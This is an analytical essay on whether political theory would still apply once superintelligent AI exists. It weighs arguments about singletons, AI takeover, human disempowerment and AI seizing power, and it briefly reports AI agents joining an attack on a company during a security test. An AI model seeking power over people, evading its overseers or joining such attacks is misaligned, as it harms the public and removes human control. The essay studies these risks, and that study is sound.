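# Whether conventional political analysis applies to superintelligent AI

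## What would it mean for political analysis to apply to superintelligent AI?

Political science studies how people with different interests compete, bargain and govern one another. Its theories cover wars, treaties, elections and coups, why rulers keep some promises and break others, and what gives anyone a right to rule. All the evidence for these theories comes from people and the organisations they staff. A superintelligent AI, if anyone builds one, would differ from both because it could outthink the people and governments around it. Whether the theories would still work in a world with such a system is an open question. The answer depends partly on the AI and partly on the theories, many of which rest on assumptions that nobody has had much reason to write down.

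Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that a machine intelligence revolution would change the context of policy so much that many customary assumptions "may become inapplicable". We still have to find out which assumptions fail and which theories depend on them. A theory of arms races and a theory of consent, for example, depend on different facts, so superintelligence could undermine one without affecting the other.

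### Superintelligence and human-level AI

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and persuasion. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defines it as a mind that far surpasses people in every field of practical importance, from scientific creativity to social skills and general wisdom. The social skills matter for political analysis because a machine that could negotiate, recruit allies and mislead opponents, and not only prove theorems, would be doing what politicians do.

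Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a less demanding standard than superintelligence and is less clearly defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions. One requires a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and another requires a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) includes the objection that people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point.

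Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept this vagueness in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They take AGI to mean roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they note that current models already exceed people in many respects but aren't general enough to qualify. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that does the same work perhaps ten times faster.

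The comparison with a large group matters for politics because the main players are organisations such as governments, armies, parties and firms, which routinely achieve things that no member could achieve alone. A machine somewhat cleverer than the cleverest individual might still lose to a competent finance ministry. A machine that meets the DeepMind bar would not lose on thinking alone, but it could still lose for lack of money, machinery, legal authority or information. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Capability is different from power, and a political analyst would largely want to know how one leads to the other.

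### The parts of political analysis

Political analysis is the set of concepts and methods that political science and institutional economics (the branch of economics that studies how rules shape behaviour) use to explain or judge power, conflict and rule. The field has a variety of theoretical approaches and methods (Toshkov 2016, *Research Design*), so there is no single theory of politics for superintelligence to confirm or refute.

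An invented case shows the main parts of political analysis. A president near the end of her second term wants to stay in office, but the constitution forbids a third. The *actors* are the president, her generals, the judges, the opposition and the crowds in the street, and each has *interests*, meaning outcomes they prefer. *Power* is the ability to get one's way against resistance, and here it depends heavily on whom the soldiers obey. The term limit and the court are *institutions*, lasting rules and bodies that shape what people expect of one another. *Legitimacy* is her right to rule, or at least the public's belief that she has one.

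An analyst can go at the case in several ways. Historical comparison means collecting other presidents who tried to outstay their limits and looking for what separated the successes from the failures. Institutional analysis starts from the rules: who appoints the judges, who pays the army, and what each official gains by obeying a rule when the others obey it too. A formal model strips the matter down to a choice and works out what follows. Suppose a general is wondering whether to join a plot against the president. The plot succeeds with probability *p*. Success brings him a gain *B*, failure costs him *C*, and staying loyal is worth zero. If he cares only about the expected result, he joins when

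*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

With *p* = 0.3, *B* = 10 and *C* = 20, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 14, so he stays in his barracks.

Some of these methods would apply better than others to a world with superintelligence. Historical comparison needs precedents, and no government has dealt with a mind far beyond human intelligence. Formal models need only assumptions, which an analyst can change, but a model with the wrong numbers will give a precise wrong answer. Bostrom and colleagues think that in such a period it would be especially valuable to reason from first principles or to draw on an extremely wide and diverse base of experience.

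### Explaining rule and justifying it

Suppose the president stays in office. Why people obey her is a question for explanatory theory, which covers what happens and why. Whether they should obey her is a question for normative theory, which covers what rule is justified.

The word "legitimacy" has both a descriptive and a normative meaning, which causes confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively, calling a regime legitimate when its participants believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Weber thought such belief made a regime more stable than self-interest or habit could. Philosophers more often use the word to mean that power is in fact justified. On a widely held view, a state can claim the right to rule and meet with enough acquiescence to be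 an effective authority, yet still lack that right. In *Critical Responsiveness*, Rossi (2024) describes why people assent to power and whether they have reason to as "two largely separate questions".

Superintelligence could undermine theories of what justifies political power but leave intact theories of why people obey. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that can talk almost any person or group into almost any position. A ruler who owned one could instil in the public the belief in legitimacy that Weber described, and Weber's account would still explain their obedience. But the system would weaken the account of the philosopher John Locke, who held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Consent that a machine can obtain at will is poor evidence that anyone had a reason to give it. To address this, Bostrom and colleagues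 suggest treating consent as valid only where the human party had a qualified AI adviser.

Conversely, a political theory can stop explaining how rulers behave while moral judgments of their behavior still apply. One theory holds that rulers treat their subjects tolerably because they live off their subjects' work. If machines did the work, the theory would no longer explain the rulers' conduct, but a starving subject would have the same complaint against them as before.

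Rossi thinks the gap between the two questions can be bridged. He proposes to count people's belief in their rulers as a justification for the rulers' power only when that power did not produce the belief. A child who learns that "father knows best" from a patriarchal family is his example of a belief that fails this test. If a super-persuader made people loyal to its owner, their loyalty would also fail, so it would not justify the owner's power.

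### Scope conditions

A scope condition is a circumstance that must hold for a theory to apply. In *Sociology Research Methods*, Chen, León-Pérez and colleagues treat boundaries of who, where and when as an essential part of a good theory, along with its concepts and the links between them. The political scientist John Patty, in the blog post *Various Thoughts and Links*, adds that these boundaries must follow from the theory's own logic. If a conclusion requires condition X, cases without X fall outside the theory, but a researcher who drops awkward cases for some other reason is just choosing a sample.

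One theory of elections holds that two competing parties drift towards the voter in the middle, because winning office takes a majority. The theory does not apply to an absolute monarchy that holds no elections, but the monarchy does not refute it. Everyone can see that the monarchy lacks elections, so the mistake of applying the theory is easier to make in a country where the ruling party holds elections and invents the results. That country has candidates, posters and ballot boxes, and an inattentive analyst might go on applying the theory even though votes no longer determine who holds office.

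Scope conditions often go unstated because they have always held. The book chapter *Scope* illustrates this with Hooke's law from physics. A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, but only up to a limit. Someone who weighs flour on a spring scale never gets near that limit and doesn't need to know about it. Superintelligence might take political theories far beyond the conditions in which they have been applied so far. People might still talk about treaties, votes and consent after the circumstances that gave them their effect are gone.

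### Conditions that superintelligence might break

**Political actors die.** People fear death, and even a dictator for life has to leave office eventually. Software need not have either trait. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can move to new hardware and that its owners can copy its full memory and restore it later. In one speculative society of digital minds that they describe, the harm from "death" may be negligible for this reason. If such a mind took the general's place and *C* fell from 20 to 1, the expected loss would be 0.7 against an expected gain of 3, and the plot would look attractive. The model still works, but what human generals did is no longer a guide to what this mind would do. The low value of *C* is an assumption, and *C* might be high again if an opponent could reach every backup or rewrite the system's goals.

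**Political actors are of few kinds and easy to count.** Politics has so far involved persons and groups of persons, and new persons take about two decades to raise. "One person, one vote" depends on nobody being able to create persons quickly. Bostrom and colleagues consider what would happen if some digital minds got the vote. Copies of a mind may share its preferences, so a digital voter could gain influence by copying itself, and the original human electorate could soon be outnumbered. A democracy would then have three bad options. It could deny equal votes to minds that are equivalent to human ones in function and experience, restrict the creation of new voters, or let voting power depend on the ability and willingness to pay for copies.

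A single superintelligence might also count as many actors. On the DeepMind definition, it may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether these instances would pool what they learn and cooperate so closely that an analyst should treat them as one actor, or specialise and compete like firms in a market. A good deal of political science is about how hard it is for people with a common interest to act together, and how useful that work is here would depend on which of these happened.

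**Actors have roughly similar cognitive abilities.** Some people are much shrewder than others, but a legislator can usually follow a central banker's testimony with help from staff, and a diplomat can usually tell a good offer from a trap. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of governance assume governors and governed are roughly similar in this way.

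**Rulers need many helpers.** Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could make it easier for a regime to survive without support from wider elites or the public. This may well be the first condition to stop holding, since machines don't need to be superintelligent to replace guards and informers.

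**Power shifts slowly enough for institutions to respond.** Bostrom and colleagues say that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to conceive and implement. A machine at the DeepMind bar, working ten times faster than a whole research field, would get through fifty years of the field's work while diplomats spent five years on a treaty. Someone would still have to build factories and weapons to turn its discoveries into power, however, and Genewein and colleagues treat the size of similar frictions in AI progress itself as an open research question.

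### Three settings, and how many powers remain

How many of these conditions fail depends on AI's role. In one setting, *people compete over AI*. Governments or companies race to build it, steal it or stop each other from getting it. The actors are familiar, and the main strain on the conditions comes from speed. In another, *people rule by means of AI*. The ruler is still a mortal human with human wants, but may no longer need human helpers. In the last, *AI systems are themselves actors or rulers*, and every condition is in doubt.

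The theory of deterrence, for example, can fare differently in each setting. To deter someone is to dissuade them by threatening harm. Two governments in a race can threaten each other's cities and data centres, as nuclear powers have done for decades. A population can threaten its ruler with strikes and revolt, but these threats lose their force if machines run the factories and the police. It is unclear what would count as harm to an AI system at all. Showing that deterrence works between governments therefore establishes little about the other two settings. One setting can also turn into another, as when the winner of a race uses its AI to govern and later leaves the governing to the AI.

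The number of independent powers also matters. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals combined. A state that could beat any single rival may not have one, because its rivals may form a coalition. A *multipolar world* is one in which several comparably powerful actors, human or AI, check one another. A *singleton* is a world order with one highest decision-maker that no rival can challenge. Bostrom (2006) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that it could block any threat to its survival or its top position, whether from inside or outside, and could control the main features of the area it rules, such as taxes and who holds which territory.

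A decisive strategic advantage could produce a singleton, since its holder could stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom also counts possible singletons that could form without such an advantage, including a democratic world republic and even a single moral code that all agents find it in their interest to adopt and enforce. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

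Theories of alliances and the balance of power would not apply to a singleton, because they require several independent powers at the top. Nor would the observation that a badly run state tends to fall behind its neighbours, lose its people to them or copy their methods. Theories of elections, coalitions and bureaucracy might still apply. Bostrom stresses that a singleton need not be monolithic, because it could contain many agents with clashing goals, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. The highest decision-maker could also be a dictator with an army of obedient machines, or an AI system that answers to no one, and theories of elections would then have very little to explain.

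## Why do some people think superintelligence would end politics?

Some people think superintelligence will do away with elections and, more broadly, that the struggle over who holds power will soon stop affecting what happens. They conclude that anyone who wants to understand the future should study engineering instead of political science. The four arguments for this view rest on different premises, so someone can reject one and still accept the others.

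### The engineering argument

Many people who expect superintelligence believe that outcomes are all or nothing and depend on alignment alone, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues against them. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or the public intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals. In its boldest form the argument runs as follows:

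1. The first superintelligence will determine almost everything that happens after it appears.
2. If it is misaligned, everyone dies, including the people who built it.
3. If it is aligned, everyone gets something close to utopia, whoever launched it.
4. Nobody in charge of AI development wants to die, so the people who make the bad outcome more likely are mistaken about the facts and have no real conflict of interest with everyone else.
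5. Money and power therefore matter only as ways to influence which kind of system comes first, and they will be useless afterwards.

Even if all of this is true, politics would end only once superintelligence arrives, and it matters a great deal today. A parliament that bans large training runs, or a president who subsidises them, influences which kind of system comes first.

Premise 3 is the weakest. An AI that faithfully serves a cruel dictator is aligned with him, but his subjects would not be living in a utopia. The argument needs another, political premise about who the builders are and what they want to show that solving the engineering problem would lead to a good life for everyone.

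Even well-meaning builders would have to decide what the system should do when a patient refuses a treatment that would save her life, who gets the houses by the sea, and whether parents may teach their children a religion that the system judges false. People who all want a good future disagree about each of these. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that aligned AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares this arrangement to a parent rewarding and punishing children, and describes it as rather close to a benevolent dictatorship.

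In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called for democratic processes to decide what values superintelligent systems should have. He argued that a handful of these systems would effectively control the robot armies and the information people see. He put the chance of a future with such processes, backed by international agreements, at roughly 25–30%.

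A defender of the engineering argument can answer that the difference between two utopias is tiny compared with the difference between either one and extinction. That may well be correct, and it is a good reason to work harder on alignment than on how to divide scarce goods such as seaside houses. But people would still disagree about goals, and the losers might have to live with the result for far longer than one term of office.

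### Shared losses

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a more careful case for something like premise 4. The journalist Kevin Roose had announced that people in favour of going fast on AI had won, because OpenAI had reinstated Sam Altman. In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace (2025) asks what they would have won. A dog that slips away from its owner and runs onto a road has beaten its owner, but whether it is better off depends on the traffic. She also recalls a childhood car journey when her little brother kept taking off his seatbelt and she kept putting it back on. She happened to be winning when a van hit the car, so her brother stayed in his seat and survived.

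Grace thinks the opposing camps in the AI risk debate share an interest, because nearly everyone gains from a great future and nearly everyone loses if humanity dies. If people abandon AI over a danger that was never real, both camps lose that future. It matters most that the people making the choices are right about the danger, and winning power doesn't make them right. Grace adds that most power contests are different, because each side gains at the other's expense.

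YonatanK, a commenter on Grace's post, objected to that last claim. He wrote that one of the most basic properties of politics is that a side can win control and then govern so badly that its own members suffer. Voters routinely ask who would be better for national security, which is different from asking who would get them a larger share of resources. He thinks political debate usually centers on what is good for the group.

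He is largely right about ordinary politics. Ministers in a wartime cabinet all want to win the war, but they still fight bitterly over strategy and over who commands. When voters share a goal but disagree about who can deliver it, political scientists call it a *valence issue*. Shared losses therefore put AI risk in the same class as wars, epidemics and bank runs, which political scientists already study. Grace's main point still holds despite the objection, but a subject doesn't lie outside politics just because "we all lose together".

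The losses are also less evenly shared than they seem. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards acceleration, replied to Grace that his disagreements with others are often about values as well as facts. Slowing AI down might delay medical advances that would save people who are now old, and people can disagree about how much extra safety would justify that delay.

Let Δ be the amount by which a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction, and let *r* be the smallest reduction that someone would accept in return for waiting a year. That person should favour the delay when

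Δ > *r*.

Commenters on Grace's post proposed very different values of *r*. Logan Riggs reasoned that about 1% of the world's people die each year, so *r* is one percentage point if superintelligence would prevent those deaths and only people now alive count. He added that someone who cared mostly about their young children would accept 0.1. Another commenter, habryka, guessed that societies would endorse something closer to 0.01. Ryan Greenblatt put his own figure at 0.002, leaving aside the chance of wars and other shocks during the delay.

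Suppose they all agreed that a year's delay would lower the risk by half a percentage point. By Riggs's first calculation, the delay would do twice as much harm as good, while by Greenblatt's figure it would do 250 times as much good as harm. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because they already agree on the facts. An old man with a failing heart and a mother of two small children could have opposite interests in the timing of superintelligence, and a government would have to decide between them.

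The same goes for the people who build AI. *Have we already lost?* argues that no major actor would knowingly launch a misaligned superintelligence out of malice, but that some may have incentives to take risks others would find unacceptable. Premise 4 of the engineering argument correctly rules out malice, but it overlooks these incentives when it concludes that only confusion could lead someone to launch one.

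### The successor argument

Another argument is aimed at proposals for the United States and China to deter each other from a bid for AI dominance. A balance of threats between two governments achieves little if neither government will be in charge. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Competition pushes both countries to build AI systems that help to build better AI systems.
2. People cannot keep up with what results, so a country that wants to stay in the race has to let its AI make the decisions.
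3. If some people merge with machines in order to keep up, the machine part will do most of the thinking and will dominate the human part.
4. Whichever country comes first, an AI ends up governing.

If the successor argument is right, neither government gains anything by winning the race. Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) describes rival cities that each rush to haul a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't conclude that hauling in a horse is a good idea just because the others are doing it. People often cite the AI race as a reason to move fast even if it greatly harms others, or to give up on coordination because the other side will never stop. Both justifications assume that moving fast is the best selfish strategy, which is false if the successor argument is right. So this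 argument for the end of politics also gives both governments a selfish reason to stop.

The conclusion also does not follow directly from premise 2. Kings have relied on ministers who understood finance far better than they did, and still dismissed them. A government might lose the ability to dismiss its AI, perhaps because it could no longer tell good advice from bad or because the AI controlled the army, but the argument has to show separately that this would happen.

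### Does AI gaining power mean that people lose it?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and will not care about human flourishing, and asks whether people would then be disempowered. He thinks the obvious argument that they would be, which treats one party's gain in power as another's loss, confuses two kinds of power.

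*Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while *power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer grows rich and gains power-to, and her patients gain some too, because healthy people can do more. Only illegitimate power-over guarantees that someone else loses. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, which they could have without anyone else losing it.

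Bales then distinguishes three losses that people might suffer. *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over them. *Incapacitation* means that they can no longer build decent lives, because they lack food, shelter or the company of others. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer has a say in the direction of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated. In one of his scenarios, humans keep control of most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems run the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say.

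AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that this could happen only if the systems' abilities fell within a "Goldilocks zone", where they were strong enough to control people but not so strong that they had little to gain from people's work and little to fear from their anger. AI might pass through this zone gradually as it improves. Or there may be no such zone, if any system strong enough to control humanity would already have no use for people.

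Incapacitation doesn't depend on the zone. A system could take the land and energy that people live on without giving anyone an order. Whether it would do so depends largely on the scope of its goals. A stock-trading system that aims only to advise on one trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such unlimited goals, and he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

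He concludes that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and the longtime AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky are true, but he calls the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. In the successor argument, "an AI ends up governing" can describe very different worlds, from ones where people starve to ones where they live comfortably under a government they can't influence. Political theorists have written about the latter situation for centuries.

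### The singleton argument

Bostrom argues that a large enough lead over rivals could allow either a human group or an AI to form a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the global level.

1. Once AI systems can do AI research, progress speeds up.
2. When progress is fast enough, even a short lead in time becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The leader uses the advantage to stop every rival from catching up.
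4. One highest decision-maker remains, and competition between independent powers is over.

Some arithmetic shows why speed matters so much in premise 2. Imagine two projects on the same path, one of them *L* months behind, and suppose that capability doubles every *d* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

If the leader is six months ahead and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. No real measure of capability is this tidy, and the rival could shorten the lead by stealing the leader's work.

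In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far above it. If the change takes hours or days, one project will probably finish before any other has begun. If it takes decades, several will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or years, either could happen.

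People who expect a quick change often point out that human level is not a special threshold for AI. *The Problem* argues that it is no ceiling on progress, and that systems with human-level generality are likely to lead quickly to systems that surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability. In the discussion under *The Problem*, one participant made the more modest claim that once AI becomes at all competitive with professionals at a task, people usually can't compete after a handful of years. Another participant replied that this revision substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover. It also matters for politics, because a handful of years is long enough for governments to hold an election or reach an arms agreement, and for rivals to copy what the leader has done.

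Forecasts of the date also vary. In an interview that Reed presents, a researcher thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but might take 10 to 20. The largest uncertainty is whether models will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at "fuzzy" ones, which call for judgement, intuition and long-term planning. Most political work is fuzzy, so an AI that outclassed every mathematician might be a mediocre negotiator for some time, and a lead in mathematics alone wouldn't be enough to rule the world. Even a system without this weakness would face delays. *A personal letter on transformative AI* lists physical experiments, messy real-world problems, regulation and slow adoption among the likely bottlenecks.

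Earlier inventions give little support to the idea that the first country to have a technology stays dominant. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of the electricity race. Thomas Edison perhaps won it, and he got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change. The singleton argument works only if AI is different, and the reason given is the feedback in premise 1. So evidence about how strongly AI speeds up AI research matters far more to the argument than evidence about how clever the systems are.

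Premise 3 is about motives. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to make itself the world's government. Bostrom discusses this case in his book and suggests that people with a great advantage might hold back because they are unsure of success, unable to agree among themselves, or content with what they have. An AI might have none of these inhibitions, but that depends on its goals and how it makes decisions, which we can't infer from its lead.

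### The argument from unpredictability

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that existing models of the future would fail once superhuman intelligence appeared. He had met the difficulty as a novelist, since he could not write convincingly about a character much cleverer than himself. Applied to politics, the argument is this:

1. To predict exactly what a player will do, you have to be able to find the move yourself.
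2. Anyone who could find all of a superintelligence's moves would be as capable as it is, and no human is.
3. After a superintelligence appears, its moves will decide most important events.
4. So no human can predict those events, and political analysis has nothing useful to contribute.

This argument is wrong because people can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A club player facing the world champion can't predict her twentieth move, but he knows she will win, because he knows that she wants to and that skill decides the game. He also knows that if she has only a king left and he has a king and queen, she can't win, however brilliant she is. Political analysts mostly predict outcomes too. They may not be able to guess a general's plan, but they can still say that his tanks won't get far without fuel.

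The comparison with chess has limits. Chess players know all the rules and each other's aims, but nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would want. An analyst can partly make up for this by asking what would be useful for nearly any aim, which is why people predict that AI systems will seek money and energy. Skill also doesn't guarantee victory. Bales notes that systems that seem superhuman can fail in ways people never would, and cites research on strategies that beat superhuman Go programs.

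Vinge's claim also conflicts with the other three arguments. If nobody can predict anything about a superintelligence, nobody can know that it will kill everyone, replace both governments or form a singleton. Anyone who uses those arguments has to accept that people can predict some things about minds greater than their own, and political scientists may then try to make such predictions too.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

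The best-known recent version of the pessimistic case is a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* calls the book "unequivocal". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers using anything like current methods can't choose what a superintelligence will want, that it will probably want things that leave no room for people, and that it would win any conflict with them. They don't claim to know how it would win, and they use the chess comparison to explain why they don't need to. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure with superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

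*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explains why developers have so little control. They write a relatively small piece of code, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person. Those numbers then produce behaviour that no human decided on. This is a good reason to doubt that the system will have exactly the goals its developers intend. But it doesn't by itself show how much the goals will differ from the intended ones, and the book's conclusion depends on their differing greatly.

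In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare humanity just because it would give up very little by doing so, as some people have suggested. Suppose it surrounds the Sun with a shell that captures its light. Leaving a gap big enough to keep the Earth lit would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light. For a billionaire with $170 billion, the same share is about $77, and billionaires do not send $77 to everyone who asks. He adds that people couldn't trade for the sunlight either, because the superintelligence could get whatever they offered using fewer resources, just as a billionaire wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit that is sold for less elsewhere.

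The point about trade is strong, and it weakens any hope that people would stay safe by being useful. The point about gifts is less convincing. If the gift is that small, even a slight concern for humanity would be enough to motivate it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such an outcome, in which AI systems endorse human welfare at least slightly and humanity survives without ever regaining control. The engineering argument relies on utopia and extinction being the only possibilities, and this is a third. The survivors would also have a great deal to settle among themselves, because they would have to divide whatever the machines left them.

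Other people who take the danger seriously are less certain than the book. *The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but on another occasion put his own estimate of the existential threat above 50%. Barnett, in his exchange under Grace's post, put the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4%. These numbers are personal judgements, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against.

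Yudkowsky and Soares still see a role for politics, because they want governments to agree internationally to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Such a ban would need votes in legislatures, inspectors in data centres and penalties for countries that cheat. Governments would have to arrange all of this while they still had power over AI developers.

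## Is AI an ordinary technology that social science can already explain?

Some scholars think political analysis needs no adapting, because "superintelligence" is the wrong concept. They group AI with electricity, markets and government offices, which social scientists have studied for generations. If they are right, arguments that superintelligence would end politics are about something that will never exist.

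This view claims both that superintelligence will not arrive soon, if it arrives at all, and that existing political analysis would cover it if it did. These claims need separate evidence. A lawyer may doubt that anyone will settle Mars this century without believing that today's property law would work there.

### Institutions as information processors

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make the most detailed case in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They build on Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI research and the study of organisations. Simon's idea of *bounded rationality* is that people have too little attention, memory and time to work out the best course of action in such a complicated world. Instead they *satisfice*, or settle for something good enough. For example, a family looking for a flat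 decides on a rent and a number of rooms, then takes the first place that meets both rather than comparing every flat in the city.

Simon used these limits to explain why large institutions exist. No official can know a whole country, but a ministry can divide the work, direct each office's attention to one part of it and pass summaries upwards. Farrell and Shalizi call such summaries *coarse-grainings*, which are descriptions that keep a few features of a complicated thing and discard the rest. Even macaques have one. Their signals of submission add up to a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Villagers can keep track of each other through gossip, but millions of strangers need more impersonal summaries, such as prices, census categories or opinion polls. When the price of flour rises, a baker can use less of it without knowing that a harvest failed.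 Markets, bureaucracies and democracies are all information processors in this sense. Farrell and Shalizi also call them *social technologies*, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations between people.

Some people can profit at others' expense from the details that a coarse-graining discards. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose, for illustration, that the top grade allows up to 3% dirt. The owner of a grain elevator buys a bushel with 1% dirt from one farmer for $1.00, and a bushel with 5% dirt from another for $0.90, the price of the grade below. He mixes them into two bushels with 3% dirt each and sells both as top grade for $1.00 each, earning ten cents from a difference that the grades ignore. Farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to explain how, because the grading looked like a technical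 matter.

### The category-error claim

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce more text. Farrell and Shalizi regard it as a coarse-graining of that text, meaning a summary that leaves out much of the detail. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease is drawing on what thousands of lawyers, landlords and tenants wrote, even though it feels like talking to a machine. In this respect LLMs resemble libraries and markets, which also let people use knowledge that no individual has. Markets have no intentions, although people often talk as if they did. Farrell and Shalizi, together with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, therefore call it a category error to treat LLMs as early versions of agents with their own motives.

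Whether an AI system is an agent or a resource like a library depends on how it behaves, not on how its model learned. A developer can give a model a goal, tools and a memory, and let it act for hours without supervision. Political scientists routinely treat bureaucracies and states as actors, though neither has a mind of its own, because doing so helps to predict what they do. An AI system could qualify as an actor in the same way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

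Farrell and Shalizi are on firmer ground about how statistical models fail. Training for good average performance improves accuracy in common cases at the price of more errors in rare ones. If a share *q* of cases is rare, the average error is

(1 − *q*)*c* + *qr*,

where *c* is the error rate in common cases and *r* the rate in rare ones. Let *q* be 1%. A model that gets 5% of common cases and 20% of rare cases wrong has an average error of 5.15%. A model that gets 4% of common cases and 80% of rare cases wrong has an average error of 4.76%, so it looks better, although it fails four out of five people in unusual circumstances.

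A benefits officer who meets an unusual case may use it to rethink what the rule is for, while an algorithm may just apply the boundary it learned, with high confidence. Similarly, LLMs that summarise public comments on a new regulation are good at finding what thousands of letters have in common but bad at picking out the one letter that reports a new problem.

### Could AI replace a bureaucracy?

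Farrell and Shalizi apply their approach to a proposal by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, who think AGI could largely overcome the limits that Simon identified. In their view, one vast system might run an entire administration quickly and without emotion, and orders from the top would reach the bottom intact. Ideas like this have had some political influence. One of the two asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the US federal government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person said it was a non-issue, since AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

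Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than carry out orders. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the Depression years, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help, and no common unit exists for the two goals. Suppose road repairs score 10 for immediate jobs and 2 for growth, while a dam scores 3 and 8. An agency that gives jobs a weight of *w* and growth a weight of 1 − *w* should repair the roads when

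10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above 6/13, or about 0.46. A computer can find that threshold instantly. Choosing *w* is a political decision, and officials face decisions like it at every level of the agency.

This part of their case is the most likely to hold for superintelligent AI, because it rests on a conflict between goals rather than on a defect of current AI. But it establishes less than they might hope. Somebody has to choose *w*, and if a superintelligent ruler did, political scientists would have no bargaining between officials over *w* to study.

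Their other examples depend on people being able to fool the AI. Senior Chinese officials judge provincial administrators by statistics such as GDP growth, so the administrators manipulate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the senior officials switched to LLM-generated reports, the administrators would slant the documents the LLM reads. That is plausible with present systems, but a provincial official might find it much harder to fool a superintelligence that could check every invoice against satellite photographs and electricity bills. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim to predict the future, but their hesitant bet, which is about LLMs, is that bureaucracies using them will be less controllable than critics fear and enthusiasts hope.

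### Capability, power and slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position from the history of technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but which people adopted gradually and kept under their control. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Their reason, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is that the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power. They expect even very capable systems to have little power of their own, because people will decide what those systems may access.

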